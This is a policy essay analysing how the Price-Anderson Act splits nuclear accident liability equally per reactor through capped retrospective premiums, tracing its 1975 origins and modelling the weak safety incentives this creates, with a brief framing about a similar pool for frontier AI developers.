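# Equal Retrospective Premiums in US Nuclear Liability Insurance, and Whether They Suit AI Developers

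## How liability for a US reactor accident is paid

The Price-Anderson Act is the US law that determines who pays when an accident at a nuclear power plant harms people or property outside the plant. Congress passed it in 1957 to bring private companies into nuclear power, which few expected them to enter without a limit on their liability. The Act requires reactor owners to insure themselves against claims from the public, and requires owners of large reactors to share each other's losses when claims from an accident exceed that insurance. In return, it caps what the whole industry can owe for one accident.

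Every large US reactor owes the same sum towards an accident at any one of them, whether its operator has run it well or badly. Some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar pool for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those companies are few and differ a good deal from one another, so the details of the equal charge matter for them too.

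The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, also enforces the Act's insurance rules. The company that holds a reactor's licence (the licensee) owes the premiums. In March 2024 Congress extended the NRC's authority under the Act by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), that date matters only for new reactors, because reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate.

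### Who is liable, and for what

The Act covers what a licensee owes to other people for injuries and deaths, damaged property, and the hotel bills of families who had to leave. Licensees buy separate insurance for damage to the plant itself, under a different NRC rule.

Claims for a reactor accident go to the plant's operator, the licensee, whose cover extends to anyone else who is legally responsible. A farmer with contaminated fields therefore need not find out whether the utility, a valve maker or a maintenance contractor was at fault, or sue all three. Lawyers call this channelling. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, a 2024 defence of the Act by the nuclear profession's association, credits channelling with bringing in suppliers who would otherwise have stayed away. After a severe release, the licensee must also give up most of its legal defences. Ordinary US property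 and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so households near the plant cannot claim on their own insurance.

### The first $500 million

An ordinary insurance policy, called the primary layer, pays first. Each reactor site carries $500 million of cover, regardless of how many reactors it has. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurance companies, writes all of these policies. Its members keep about two-thirds of the risk and pass the rest to other insurers.

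For large reactors, the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, requires this layer to be the most that private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so its size has little to do with what an accident might cost. The requirement rises when insurers can offer more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) raised it from $450 million to $500 million for that reason, effective January 2024.

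Licensees pay for this layer annually, in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and about $1.5 million across all sites.

So far the primary layer has been enough. The worst US case, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. According to the American Nuclear Society, the nuclear insurance pools paid roughly $522 million on all their liability policies from 1957 to the end of 2018. Nobody has yet had to pay into the layer above, so any account of how it would perform is based only on its rules.

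### The shared layer above it

The secondary layer applies once claims exceed $500 million or look likely to. In this layer, the licensees insure one another through a retrospective premium, which is due only after a loss has happened. The Act calls this a deferred premium.

No one collects the money for the secondary tier in advance. The "about $15 billion" that the NRC's backgrounder says this tier "contains" is the amount reactor owners have promised to pay if asked. The tier's master policy, printed in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, limits the insurers' liability to the premium they have "actually received" plus any contingent liability they have taken on themselves.

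The statute caps each licensee's charge at its pro rata, or proportional, share of the claims and costs. Shares are based on the number of covered reactors, not on their output, their owners' revenue or the danger they pose, so a company with ten covered reactors pays ten shares. A covered reactor is generally one rated at 100 megawatts of electricity or more, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the country. Smaller reactors are outside the pool, and some clusters of modular reactors count as a single reactor.

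The statute also caps the charge. For a loss *L* that is larger than the primary cover *P*, with *N* covered reactors and a cap of *C* on each, the assessment *A* on every reactor is

*A* = min( *C*, (*L* − *P*) / *N* )

For each reactor, the owner owes an equal share of the loss above the primary layer, or the cap if that is smaller. The formula does not depend on which reactor had the accident, so that reactor's owner pays the same *A* for it as is owed for any other reactor.

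The current rule, in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, sets *C* at $158,026,000 per reactor per accident. Insurers can collect at most $24,714,000 of this per reactor in any calendar year. The NRC may let an owner of several reactors pay less in a given year if the full sum would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers. The owner still owes the difference later, with interest, so the relief delays payment without changing the equal shares.

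If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each reactor also owes a surcharge equal to its even share of the excess, up to 5 percent of the cap, or about $7.9 million. The most any reactor can owe for one accident is therefore $165.9 million.

### How current the numbers are

The NRC has to adjust the cap and the yearly limit for inflation every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) made the latest change, lifting the cap from $131,056,000. The next should come in 2028. (The 2023 notice gives the rise in consumer prices as 24.44 percent, but the cap went up by only 20.6 percent. The new cap looks right all the same: it matches the rise in the price index from May 2018, the month behind the previous adjustment, whereas the 24.44 percent starts from a different and lower index figure.)

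In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool, including 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed unit in California that still takes part. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page limits the pool to operating reactors, which seems to conflict with San Onofre 1's participation, but the NRC's statement is more specific. In March 2026, Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that the NRC had graded 95 operating reactors, one more than in July 2025.

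The newcomer is probably Palisades in Michigan, a closed plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) cleared to run again. The NRC withdrew six exemptions that Palisades had held as a closed plant. *Palisades Nuclear Plant Gets Regulatory Green Light to Restart*, a summary by the policy-tracking site PRIA, lists secondary liability insurance among them, so the pool may now include 96 reactors. But *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the accounts of the reactor owner Constellation, still gave the industry's limit as $16.3 billion at the end of 2025. That figure fits 95 reactors, while 96 would make it $16.4 billion. The sums below use 95, and one more reactor would hardly change them.

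### Two accidents, worked through

Take an accident that does $5 billion of damage to the public, and another that does $20 billion.

| | $5 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer pays | $500 million | $500 million |
| Excess divided by 95 | $47.4 million | $205.3 million |
| Each reactor owes, after the cap | $47.4 million | $158.0 million |
| Surcharge on each reactor | none | $7.9 million |
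| All 95 reactors together pay | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Damage left without cover | none | $3.7 billion |

In the smaller accident, no reactor's payments come near the cap, but the yearly limit spreads them over two years. Each reactor pays $24.7 million in the first year and the remaining $22.7 million in the second. The whole pool can raise only about $2.3 billion a year.

The larger accident exhausts both layers at about $16.3 billion. A reactor paying $24.7 million a year would need six full years and part of a seventh to pay off its $158 million. Victims might be paid sooner, because if the yearly limit leaves too little for valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the money or, where Congress allows, borrow it from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest. But the advance depends on a vote in Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes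 that the yearly limit could slow payments to the public. Once payouts passed 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

A figure of $20 billion is plausible on the industry's own estimates. Licensees who apply to renew a licence estimate the off-site cost of a severe accident, and the NRC collected those estimates for a 2021 report to Congress. They ran from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, and the top of that range is more than three times what the two layers could pay. The American Nuclear Society cites the range to argue that a US accident would do less damage than the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which it puts at above $200 billion, and it may well be right.

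The Congressional Research Service estimates that a Fukushima-like release from three reactors at one site would count three times in the secondary layer, raising the liability limit to $47.8 billion. On that reading, operators could owe almost $500 million for each reactor in the country.

### Above the ceiling

The $16.3 billion is also the liability cap, the most that the licensee and everyone else covered by its insurance can owe for one accident. For large reactors, the law sets the cap equal to the insurance they must carry plus the surcharge, not at a fixed dollar amount, so it rises or falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor joins or leaves the pool.

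For damage above the cap, Congress promised in the Act to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to give the public "full and prompt compensation". The President must send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, one or more compensation plans and possible sources of funding within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap. Congress could appropriate public funds or levy a further charge on the licensees, an option the Act expressly leaves open. The Act doesn't specify an amount or a source of funding. In the $20 billion case, victims would receive on average 81 cents for each dollar of damage until Congress acted.

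Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims might wait longer for payment through ordinary lawsuits, or never receive it. This decades-old debate concerns a transfer between the public and the industry as a whole. The equal charge creates a separate transfer within the industry, and a law could keep either the cap or the equal charge without the other.

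### What an equal share does to incentives

An insurer that can tell good risks from bad ones will normally charge a risk-based premium, which varies with each customer's expected loss. Suppose two reactors could each have an accident costing $4.5 billion above the primary layer, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at the first and 1 in 100,000 at the second. (These odds are invented.) The expected loss is $450,000 a year at the first reactor and $45,000 at the second, and risk-based premiums would differ accordingly. If the two operators instead agree to split any loss equally, each can expect to pay an average of $247,500 a year over the long run. The safer reactor's operator would then pay about $200,000 a year more than its own expected loss, which economists call a cross-subsidy to the riskier reactor's operator.

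Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care that comes from knowing that someone else will bear part of the loss. In a pool of 95 reactors, each dollar of damage between $500 million and about $15.5 billion costs the owner of a single reactor roughly one cent in retrospective premiums, even if the accident happened at that reactor through the owner's neglect. A company with twenty reactors would pay 21 cents of the same dollar, so owners of large fleets bear more of the loss they cause. Above the liability cap, further damage adds nothing to any owner's premiums. Operators still have reasons to take care, since an accident on this scale would also wreck a very expensive plant, but the retrospective premium adds little to those reasons.

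Full liability would not necessarily do better. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it might owe, and the threat of damages beyond its means does little to deter it. If a firm's only large asset is a reactor that has just melted down, a $2 billion bill would bankrupt it much as a $20 billion bill would. The pool would still get money to victims, because the licensees of 94 other reactors owe their shares. However, the pool also depends on companies' ability to pay, since premiums fall due after the loss and the companies may have to pay them perhaps six or seven years later. Licensees must therefore show the NRC every year that they could pay, and if one defaults, the NRC can pay its share and then recover the money from it.

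## The 1975 law and why every reactor owes the same sum

The secondary layer did not exist until the late 1970s. Under the 1957 Act, the federal government instead promised to indemnify reactor owners (pay claims in their place) for up to $500 million per accident. Private insurers could then offer $60 million, which brought the liability limit to $560 million. The government's share shrank whenever insurers offered more. By 1975, private policies covered $125 million of the $560 million and the government covered the other $435 million.

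The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both chambers of Congress, had long held that the industry should eventually carry this risk itself. In July 1973 it asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, for proposals. The committee took up, with some changes, a plan from the insurance pools that wrote the primary policies. If damages from an accident exceeded the coverage under those policies, every licensee would pay a deferred premium towards the excess.

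Congress passed a first version of the law in 1974. President Ford vetoed it over a section, unrelated to premiums, that would have let Congress cancel the law after he signed it. A year later, Cannon (1975) recommended in *H.R. 8631*, a memorandum to Ford, that he sign the second version, and he did. Cannon's file includes the committee's report on the bill, which the committee intended as the definitive legislative history of the changes.

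### Replacing the government one reactor at a time

The 1975 law created a "standard deferred premium" of between $2 million and $5 million for each large reactor and left the NRC to pick the figure. The government remained liable for whatever part of the $560 million the two private layers did not reach. With *P* for the primary cover, *N* for the number of reactors and *C* for the premium, all in millions of dollars, the government's remaining exposure *G* was

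*G* = max( 0, 560 − *P* − *N* × *C* )

Each newly licensed reactor therefore reduced the government's exposure by *C*. Once *G* reached zero, the indemnity for large reactors would end and the liability limit would start to rise with each additional reactor.

The committee wanted that to happen by 1985. It worked out the date for four possible premiums, using the NRC's forecast of reactor numbers and assuming the primary layer stayed at $125 million.

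| Premium per reactor | First year with no government indemnity | Reactors forecast for that year | Both private layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1986 | 218 | $561 million |
| $3 million | 1984 | 165 | $620 million |
| $4 million | 1982 | 116 | $589 million |
| $5 million | 1980 | 88 | $565 million |

The NRC chose $5 million, the top of the range, but utilities built reactors more slowly than it had forecast. The 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982. By then the primary layer had grown to $160 million, and 80 premiums of $5 million added $400 million, for a total of exactly $560 million. The longer-term forecast of 285 operating reactors by 1989 was much less accurate, as the pool had 103 in 2005.

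The committee expected the NRC to include reactors that already had licences in the plan. It wrote that leaving them out would cause confusion and postpone the end of the indemnity.

The law did not specify what each licensee's "pro rata share" should be proportional to. The committee counted reactors, and in its worked example it multiplied 100 reactors by $3 million to get $300 million.

### What the companies could afford

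The $5 million ceiling came from the committee's fear that "a too-high potential liability" would hamper the smaller utilities when they tried to raise capital. A utility that builds a reactor has to borrow heavily, and its lenders will consider what it might owe, even if the chance is slight.

In 1976 the finance professor Ronald Melicher devised a method to test how a retrospective premium would affect a company's finances. The NRC updated his analysis in 1979, 1983, 1998 and 2020. The latest update appears in a draft report to Congress, which Hanson (2021) approved as the NRC's chairman in *SECY-21-0072*.

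The 2020 update used the 2018 accounts of eight companies. The analysts treated the retrospective premium as an expense before tax and calculated how far premiums of different sizes would reduce three financial indicators. They then compared the reductions with Melicher's criteria for financial hardship. In a separate test, they calculated how much of a company's cash flow a premium would absorb and how many reactors' premiums the company could pay from that cash flow. This test matters most for companies with many reactors, because they owe a premium for each one.

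A weakness of this method is that it relies on accounts from an ordinary year. If the NRC ordered similar reactors to shut while it investigated a severe accident, their owners would lose income just as the premiums fell due.

These studies use financial inputs such as earnings and cash, so a rich company with a badly run plant passes more easily than a poor company with an excellent one. They can help justify how high the charge is, but they cannot justify charging both companies the same amount, because they don't measure how likely either is to have an accident.

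### From $5 million to $95.8 million

The 1988 amendments raised the cap on each reactor's charge from $5 million to $63 million per accident and tied it to inflation. For a pool of 100 reactors, that raised the secondary layer from $500 million to $6.3 billion. Charges could not exceed $10 million per reactor in any one year.

The rise looks smaller when measured by the most an owner could owe in a year. The table compares each law's yearly limit with the old $5 million, adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index. An owner might have had to pay that $5 million all at once.

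| Amendments | Most a reactor could owe per accident | Most it could owe in one year | The old $5 million in that year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $5 million | left to the NRC | $5 million |
| 1988 | $63 million | $10 million | about $11 million |
| 2005 | $95.8 million | $15 million | about $18 million |

Adjusted for inflation, then, the yearly burden of a single accident has not grown since 1975. Congress made the pool much larger by having owners pay for six years or more instead of one. This fits the affordability studies, which estimate what a company can pay in a year, and explains why such a large increase in the cap would not necessarily have bankrupted any owner.

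The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Report 109-99* (2005) shows the cap rising from $63 million to $95.8 million, but inflation adjustments had already brought it to $95.8 million. The 2005 law wrote that existing figure into the statute. It also raised the yearly limit from $10 million to $15 million and tied it to inflation as well. With 103 reactors, the pool could now raise about $1.5 billion a year instead of $1 billion. The same law let some clusters of small modular reactors count as one. The Congressional Budget Office expected the higher limit to cost owners little over the next five years, because an accident that large was unlikely.

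The NRC had already suggested doubling the yearly limit to $20 million in 1998. It expected a number of reactors to close over the following decade, which would leave fewer owners to contribute and less money for victims each year. Several senators included the increase in bills. Then, in letters to the committee chairmen, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) withdrew the suggestion because owners now wanted to run their reactors for longer and some were considering new ones.

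As the episode shows, charging by the reactor means the pool loses a full share whenever a reactor closes, however small or safe it was. The obvious remedy is to charge the remaining reactors more.

### A fee that grew with the reactor, and a discount that disappeared

Congress did base another charge on reactor size, the yearly fee that owners paid while the government indemnified them. The Act set this fee at $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, which is the heat a reactor can produce. The owner of a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity paid $90,000 a year, and the owner of one half that size paid $45,000. Capacity is a crude measure of danger, but it partly reflects how bad an accident could be, because a larger reactor generally holds more radioactive material.

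The fee is still in the statute, as the text on OpenJurist shows. The 1975 law amended the statute to let the NRC reduce the fee as private cover grew. It also created a premium that, unlike the fee, did not depend on a reactor's capacity, though both paid for much the same protection.

The 1975 law made equal premiums the default, but it allowed the NRC to set "amounts less than the standard premium for individual facilities". The NRC could consider a reactor's size, its location and "other factors pertaining to the hazard". The vetoed bill had contained the same power, which the AEC described in a letter to the President's budget office, preserved in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974).

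The NRC could set a lower premium than the standard one, for a remote or small reactor for example, but it could not set a higher one, whatever the reactor's faults. The law listed size and location as factors and did not mention how well the operator ran the plant, though the phrase "other factors" might have covered that. The committee did not press the NRC to use this power, and wrote only that the clause permitted variations if the NRC found them warranted.

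The NRC seems not to have found discounts warranted. With 80 reactors, the two private layers could total $560 million only if every reactor owed the full $5 million, so no discount can have been in force when they reached that total in November 1982. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that if the NRC had taken $1 million off one reactor's premium, the government would have had to cover that $1 million, and the indemnity would have lasted longer.

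The law no longer included this power by 2005. The Senate committee's report reproduces the law as it stood before that year's amendments, without the sentence about hazard. Congress probably removed that sentence in 1988, when it rewrote much of the Act.

The NRC could once have charged a safer reactor less, but now it can only give an owner more time to pay. It may grant hardship relief, though not to the owner of a single reactor, however poor. It may also accept a smaller payment in a given year when more than one nuclear accident happens in the same calendar year. In both cases, the owner still owes the postponed sum, with interest tied to the Treasury's borrowing rate. The delay has some value because most companies would pay more to borrow for themselves.

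### Why equal shares?

The committee gave no reason in its 1974 and 1975 reports for making the standard premium equal. It mentioned rival plans, including a system of contingent fees from the AEC's staff and proposals from a law professor, a former AEC general counsel and a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner. It referred readers to a separate volume for these plans and did not explain why it rejected them. Any explanation for the equal premium therefore has to draw on what the committee wrote about other parts of the plan it chose.

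Congress clearly wanted to replace a fixed sum by a target date, and a standard premium made that easy to plan. The committee multiplied the premium by the NRC's forecast of how many reactors would be running to work out when the government could withdraw. This motive is well documented for the size of the premium and for bringing existing reactors into the pool, and it would also explain the unused discount. That it explains why the premiums were equal is an inference. Counting reactors was convenient, but the government already billed owners by thermal capacity, so Congress could have reached the same total by using a forecast of total capacity and setting a premium per kilowatt.

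Another possible reason is a shortage of data. In its 1974 report, also in the White House file, the committee acknowledged that no one had enough experience of major accidents to calculate their probability directly, so analysts had to infer it. The most ambitious attempt was the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It put the yearly chance of an accident causing $150 million of damage at about 1 in 1,000 for a group of 100 reactors. A figure for the whole group is little help in deciding what to charge for any one reactor.

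The lack of data is on record, but no one in the committee's reports connects it with the equal charge. The discount clause is evidence against a connection, since Congress evidently thought the NRC could tell some reactors from others. Insurers also price the primary layer plant by plant. Poor data may explain why nobody proposed a finely graded premium, but not why a reactor near a large city should owe the same as one in open country, because that difference is visible on a map.

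The documented reason for the $5 million ceiling is ability to pay, which explains equal payments only when losses are large. If what the weakest utility can afford determines the cap for everyone, and a loss is large enough for every owner to reach that cap, they all pay the same. Smaller losses could be split unequally without anyone reaching the cap. Ability to pay is also a reason to charge richer companies more.

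Ease of collection is a plausible reason for charging every reactor the same premium, but it is an inference. Congress worried about owners who might not pay. It had the NRC guarantee the premiums, and it let the agency secure repayment with claims on a defaulter's plant and revenue, or with automatic loss of the licence. Insurers told the committee they could cover up to $30 million of defaults at first. An equal charge leaves owners little to dispute. If premiums depended on hazard, an owner facing a large bill might contest its rating while victims waited. However, the NRC could have prevented most of these disputes by settling the ratings before any accident, as insurers do. Nothing in the committee's reports suggests that anyone considered the possibility of such disputes.

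The last possible reason is that every owner benefits from the liability limit and so should pay the same for it. A similar idea came up when publicly owned utilities testified. Some state constitutions forbid public bodies to lend their credit or to spend money for other than public purposes, and these utilities feared that paying for another company's accident might break these rules. The committee replied that the premium did not make one licensee responsible for another's debts and had "fundamentally the same status" as any other insurance premium. It gave the NRC power to limit the yearly charge partly to make that clear. On this view, each owner buys the same cover at the same price.

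The cover is worth more to an owner whose reactor is more likely to have an accident, or whose neighbours would suffer more damage, because that owner gains more from the pool's money and from the limit on liability. So although the shared benefit is a good reason to make every owner pay something, it is a poor reason to charge them all the same sum. The view that this reason guided Congress is also only an inference from an answer to a different question.

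The committee's report contains an argument about incentives, but it concerns the liability limit. Representative Teno Roncalio of Wyoming, who dissented from the report, argued that any company behaves more responsibly when it bears full financial responsibility. He quoted a former AEC commissioner, William Kriegsman, who had predicted that without the Act nuclear valves would come off the assembly line "in a lot better shape". Roncalio wanted to abolish the limit and have the industry buy its insurance on the open market, where insurers would have had good reason to charge riskier plants more.

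A Columbia University study that the committee relied on judged each option by four criteria, including whether the nuclear industry would bear the cost of its own accidents. For that criterion, it treated the industry as a single body. Roncalio did much the same, and nobody in the committee's report asks how to divide the cost between careful and careless operators.

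## What a badly run reactor pays before and after an accident

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) charges careless operators more than careful ones, but only in the primary layer. If two reactors have the same size and design and similar surroundings, but one is well run and the other badly run, the owner of the badly run reactor pays ANI more each year for its $500 million policy. When an accident at any US reactor costs more than that reactor's primary policy covers, both owners owe the same retrospective premium.

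### How ANI sets the yearly premium

*The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 NRC report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, describes how ANI sets a reactor's premium. Its underwriters look at the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually vary the most and affect the premium most. For location, the underwriters consider how many people live within a given radius, what their property is worth, and the risks from earthquakes and weather.

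The two reactors here differ in operating history, which includes releases of radioactive material, performance under regulation and what the industry calls abnormal occurrences. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) compares each reactor with all the others it insures and applies a credit or a charge to the premium. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect plants partly to collect rating information, and they also recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller. ANI seems to take a similar interest in new projects. An episode of *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, stresses safety culture and covers how ANI assesses sites, advanced designs and new kinds of owner.

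In 2019 the average premium was $987,000 for a site with one reactor, $1.5 million for two and $1.9 million for three. Each extra reactor adds less to the premium because the reactors at a site share one policy limit. The NRC's 2025 average for one reactor was $1.1 million, or about 22 cents for each $100 of cover, the same rate as in 2019.

These are small sums for a power plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour (an assumed price) takes in $40,000 an hour, so the average premium equals a little over a day's sales. Even if ANI charged a badly run plant double, the extra premium would cost its owner about as much as one more day of shutdown a year.

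ANI can't calculate these premiums from past losses because there have been too few. Three Mile Island used about half of the $140 million that private insurers then had available. Arceneaux and colleagues call underwriting judgment the "predominant factor" in the rating. Underwriters can rank reactors by features that plausibly make an accident more likely or more expensive, but they have too few large claims to test whether the differences in premiums are the right size.

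For the secondary layer, ANI charged every reactor a flat $30,000 in 2019. The fee pays for administration, including emergency training, and for ANI's promise to advance up to $30 million if owners default after one accident, or $60 million after several. ANI can recover those advances with interest, so it carries almost none of the accident risk above the primary layer and has little financial reason to work out which reactors are most likely to cause losses that large.

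### Refunds that depend on everyone's claims

ANI puts about 75 percent of each liability premium into a reserve fund that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25 percent covers engineering, administration, taxes, commissions and profit. After ten years, ANI returns part of the reserve to policyholders under its Industry Credit Rating Plan. The amount depends on claims across the whole industry.

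By 2018, ANI had returned $782 million, or about 62 percent of the reserve premiums that policyholders paid from 1957 to 2008. The share varies widely by year; policyholders got back about 22 percent of the 1989 reserve premiums and 92 percent of those from 2008. The insurers keep the investment income, which makes up around half of what they earn on these risks. The refund plan doesn't cover the secondary layer's flat fee, so none of it is returned.

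A well-run plant therefore receives a smaller refund when a badly run plant has claims. The plan may also shrink the penalty for a poor record. Suppose ANI added $100,000 to a plant's 2008 premium because of its poor record. Policyholders got back 70 percent of their total premiums for that year, so if refunds are proportional to premiums, the owner got back $70,000 of the penalty in 2018. With interest at 5 percent, the penalty cost the owner about $57,000 in 2008 money.

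Insurers had a reason for pooling their experience this way, at least for property insurance. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes a scheme for damage to the plants themselves, which five actuaries designed and which took effect in March 1972. The insurance pools had earned about $47 million in premiums since 1959 and incurred nearly $15 million in losses. The largest loss was about $3.5 million, but a single accident could have cost them $100 million.

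The actuaries adjusted everyone's rates by the same factor. They split each loss at $5 million, calling the part below "normal" and the part above "excess". With *A* for actual losses and *E* for expected losses, each as a fraction of premiums, they multiplied the standard rate by

*M* = ( *A*(normal) + *Z* × *A*(excess) + (1 − *Z*) × *E*(excess) ) / *E*(total)

The credibility factor *Z* is the weight the actuaries gave to actual experience of large losses. They based it on *P* / (*P* + $500 million), rounded to steps, where *P* is the premium earned over 20 years. In McClure's example, premiums of $48 million give a *Z* of 0.10, so 20 years without a large loss would get a tenth of the weight and judgment would get the rest. Every plant's rate would then fall by 4.9 percent, whatever its own losses.

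McClure explains that rating each plant on its own losses would have produced either "very wide swings" in its rates or a formula that barely responded to those losses. This is a good argument against basing premiums on claims, since a plant can be badly run for decades without one. The argument is weaker for inspection findings and equipment failures, which are far more frequent and which ANI does use to set its liability premiums.

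### The bill after a $10 billion accident

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The primary layer pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The badly run reactor's owner owes $100 million whether the accident happened there, at the well-run reactor, or at a third plant a thousand miles away. A company with twenty reactors owes $2 billion in each case.

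The yearly limit on payments slightly reduces the burden because, as Earth Track, a group that criticises energy subsidies, points out, premiums spread over about six years are worth less than their face value. With the first payment due at once and interest at 5 percent, the full $158 million has a present value of about $139 million. This discount is also the same for every owner.

### What an owner's own risk costs it

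How much the secondary layer rewards care depends on how much an owner expects to pay because of its own reactor, compared with what it expects to pay because of everyone else's. This calculation assumes that the 95 reactors together have a 0.005 chance a year, or once in 200 years, of a core-damage accident, in which the fuel overheats and is damaged. It also assumes that one in ten such accidents does enough damage outside the plant to exhaust the layer, so that every reactor owes the full $166 million including the surcharge. It leaves out smaller accidents, which would add something to these payments.

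The chance of a full assessment is then 0.0005 a year, so the obligation costs each reactor's owner an average of about $83,000 a year. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, only about $870 of that, or one ninety-fifth, is due to the risk of an accident at the owner's own reactor. An owner who halved that risk would save about $440 a year in expected premiums, while the owners of the other 94 reactors would save about $41,000 a year between them.

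Nobody knows the two probabilities well. Three Mile Island happened early in the industry's history, which might suggest a probability above 0.005. A strong containment building could make severe releases rarer than one in ten.

| Chance of core damage across the fleet, per year | Share of those accidents that exhaust the layer | Expected yearly cost per reactor | Part due to the owner's own reactor |
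|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 in 10 | $83,000 | $870 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | $17,000 | $170 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 10 | $332,000 | $3,500 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 100 | $8,300 | $87 |
| 0.005 | all | $830,000 | $8,700 |

The dollar amounts change a hundredfold, but the owner's own reactor accounts for about 1 percent of the cost in every row. That fraction depends only on the number of reactors, as long as they are equally risky. Write *p*(*i*) for the yearly chance that reactor *i* has an accident that exhausts the layer, and *C* for the $166 million. The expected yearly cost for any one reactor is

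*C* × ( *p*(1) + *p*(2) + … + *p*(95) )

The owner's *p* counts the same in that sum as any other owner's, so the owner of one reactor gains as much financially from a repair at someone else's plant as from the same repair at its own.

If one reactor is ten times as likely as each of the others to have such an accident, every owner's expected cost, including that of the badly run reactor's owner, rises from $83,000 to about $91,000 a year. The badly run reactor accounts for about $830,000 a year of the pool's expected losses, so the owners of the other 94 reactors pay a cross-subsidy of $739,000, or about $7,900 per reactor. That is small enough that none of them has much reason to complain.

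A company with twenty reactors pays twenty shares after an accident, so an average reactor's own risk costs the company about $17,500 a year, compared with $870 for a company with one reactor.

### The owner's own plant

An owner whose reactor core melts also loses the reactor, and that loss isn't shared equally across the industry. On the same assumptions, each reactor has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of core damage in a year. If the owner's uninsured loss would be $2 billion, the expected loss is about $105,000 a year, roughly 120 times the $870. For the reactor with ten times the risk, it is more than $1 million a year.

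Property insurance reduces this incentive. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site to stabilise and decontaminate the reactor after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, now sells it to licensees. But even if insurance covered nine-tenths of the $2 billion, the remaining tenth would still be worth about twelve times as much to the owner as its own risk in the secondary layer.

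Fear of losing the plant gives owners a strong reason to prevent meltdowns, but much less reason to limit the harm a meltdown would cause, because the plant is lost either way. If an owner strengthened the containment so that one core-damage accident in twenty would exhaust the layer instead of one in ten, its expected plant loss would hardly change, and its expected retrospective premiums would fall by about $440 a year. Most of the benefit would go to other owners and to the neighbours. Public liability ought to matter most for this kind of precaution, but the equal charge gives owners almost no reward for it.

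### Charging by hazard, by record or by fault

A pool could charge some reactors more because they are inherently more dangerous, because their operators have performed badly, or because their owners caused the accident. The 1975 law's unused discount was a limited form of the first approach, and the amendment notes on OpenJurist confirm that Congress removed it in 1988.

Charging by hazard would make it more expensive to build a large reactor near a city. But the owner of an existing plant cannot move it, and a higher charge would give that owner no reason to run it better. The owners of our two reactors, which differ only in how well their operators run them, would still pay the same.

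Charging by past record would make badly run reactors pay more than well-run ones. Suppose the law doubled the share of one badly run reactor. After the $10 billion accident, its owner would owe $198 million and the owner of every other reactor about $99 million. The present cap would reduce the $198 million to $158 million, and the others would pay slightly more to make up the difference. After an accident that exhausted the layer, every owner would owe the cap for each reactor, so the doubling would have no effect. For a larger share to matter in the worst accidents, the law would also have to raise the badly run reactor's cap.

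Under a rule based on fault, a negligent owner would pay double after an accident at its own reactor. This would require no predictions, but the owner would pay extra only after its own accident, which is very unlikely in any one year, whereas an owner with a bad record would pay double after an accident at any reactor if the rule were based on records. Under the fault rule, the owner would also have just lost a reactor and might be unable to pay.

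The table compares these rules with shares in exact proportion to risk. It assumes, as before, that one reactor is ten times as risky as each of the others, and that the cap is raised where necessary to apply a rule. It also assumes that every accident is the owner's fault, which makes the fault rule look stronger than it would be in practice.

| How the pool divides the cost | Expected yearly cost, ordinary reactor | Expected yearly cost, badly run reactor | What the badly run reactor's owner saves by reaching ordinary risk |
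|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $91,000 | $91,000 | $8,000 |
| Double share after own accident | $92,000 | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Double share for a poor record | $91,000 | $182,000 | $99,000 |
| Share in proportion to risk | $83,000 | $830,000 | $747,000 |

Doubling the share for a poor record increases the reward for improvement about twelvefold, but at the price assumed above, that reward is still worth only two and a half hours of electricity sales a year. A plant that had to shut for a week of repairs to clear its record would lose far more in sales than it saved, at least in the first few decades. Only shares proportional to risk come close to a serious sum, and even those would cost the badly run reactor less than a day's sales.

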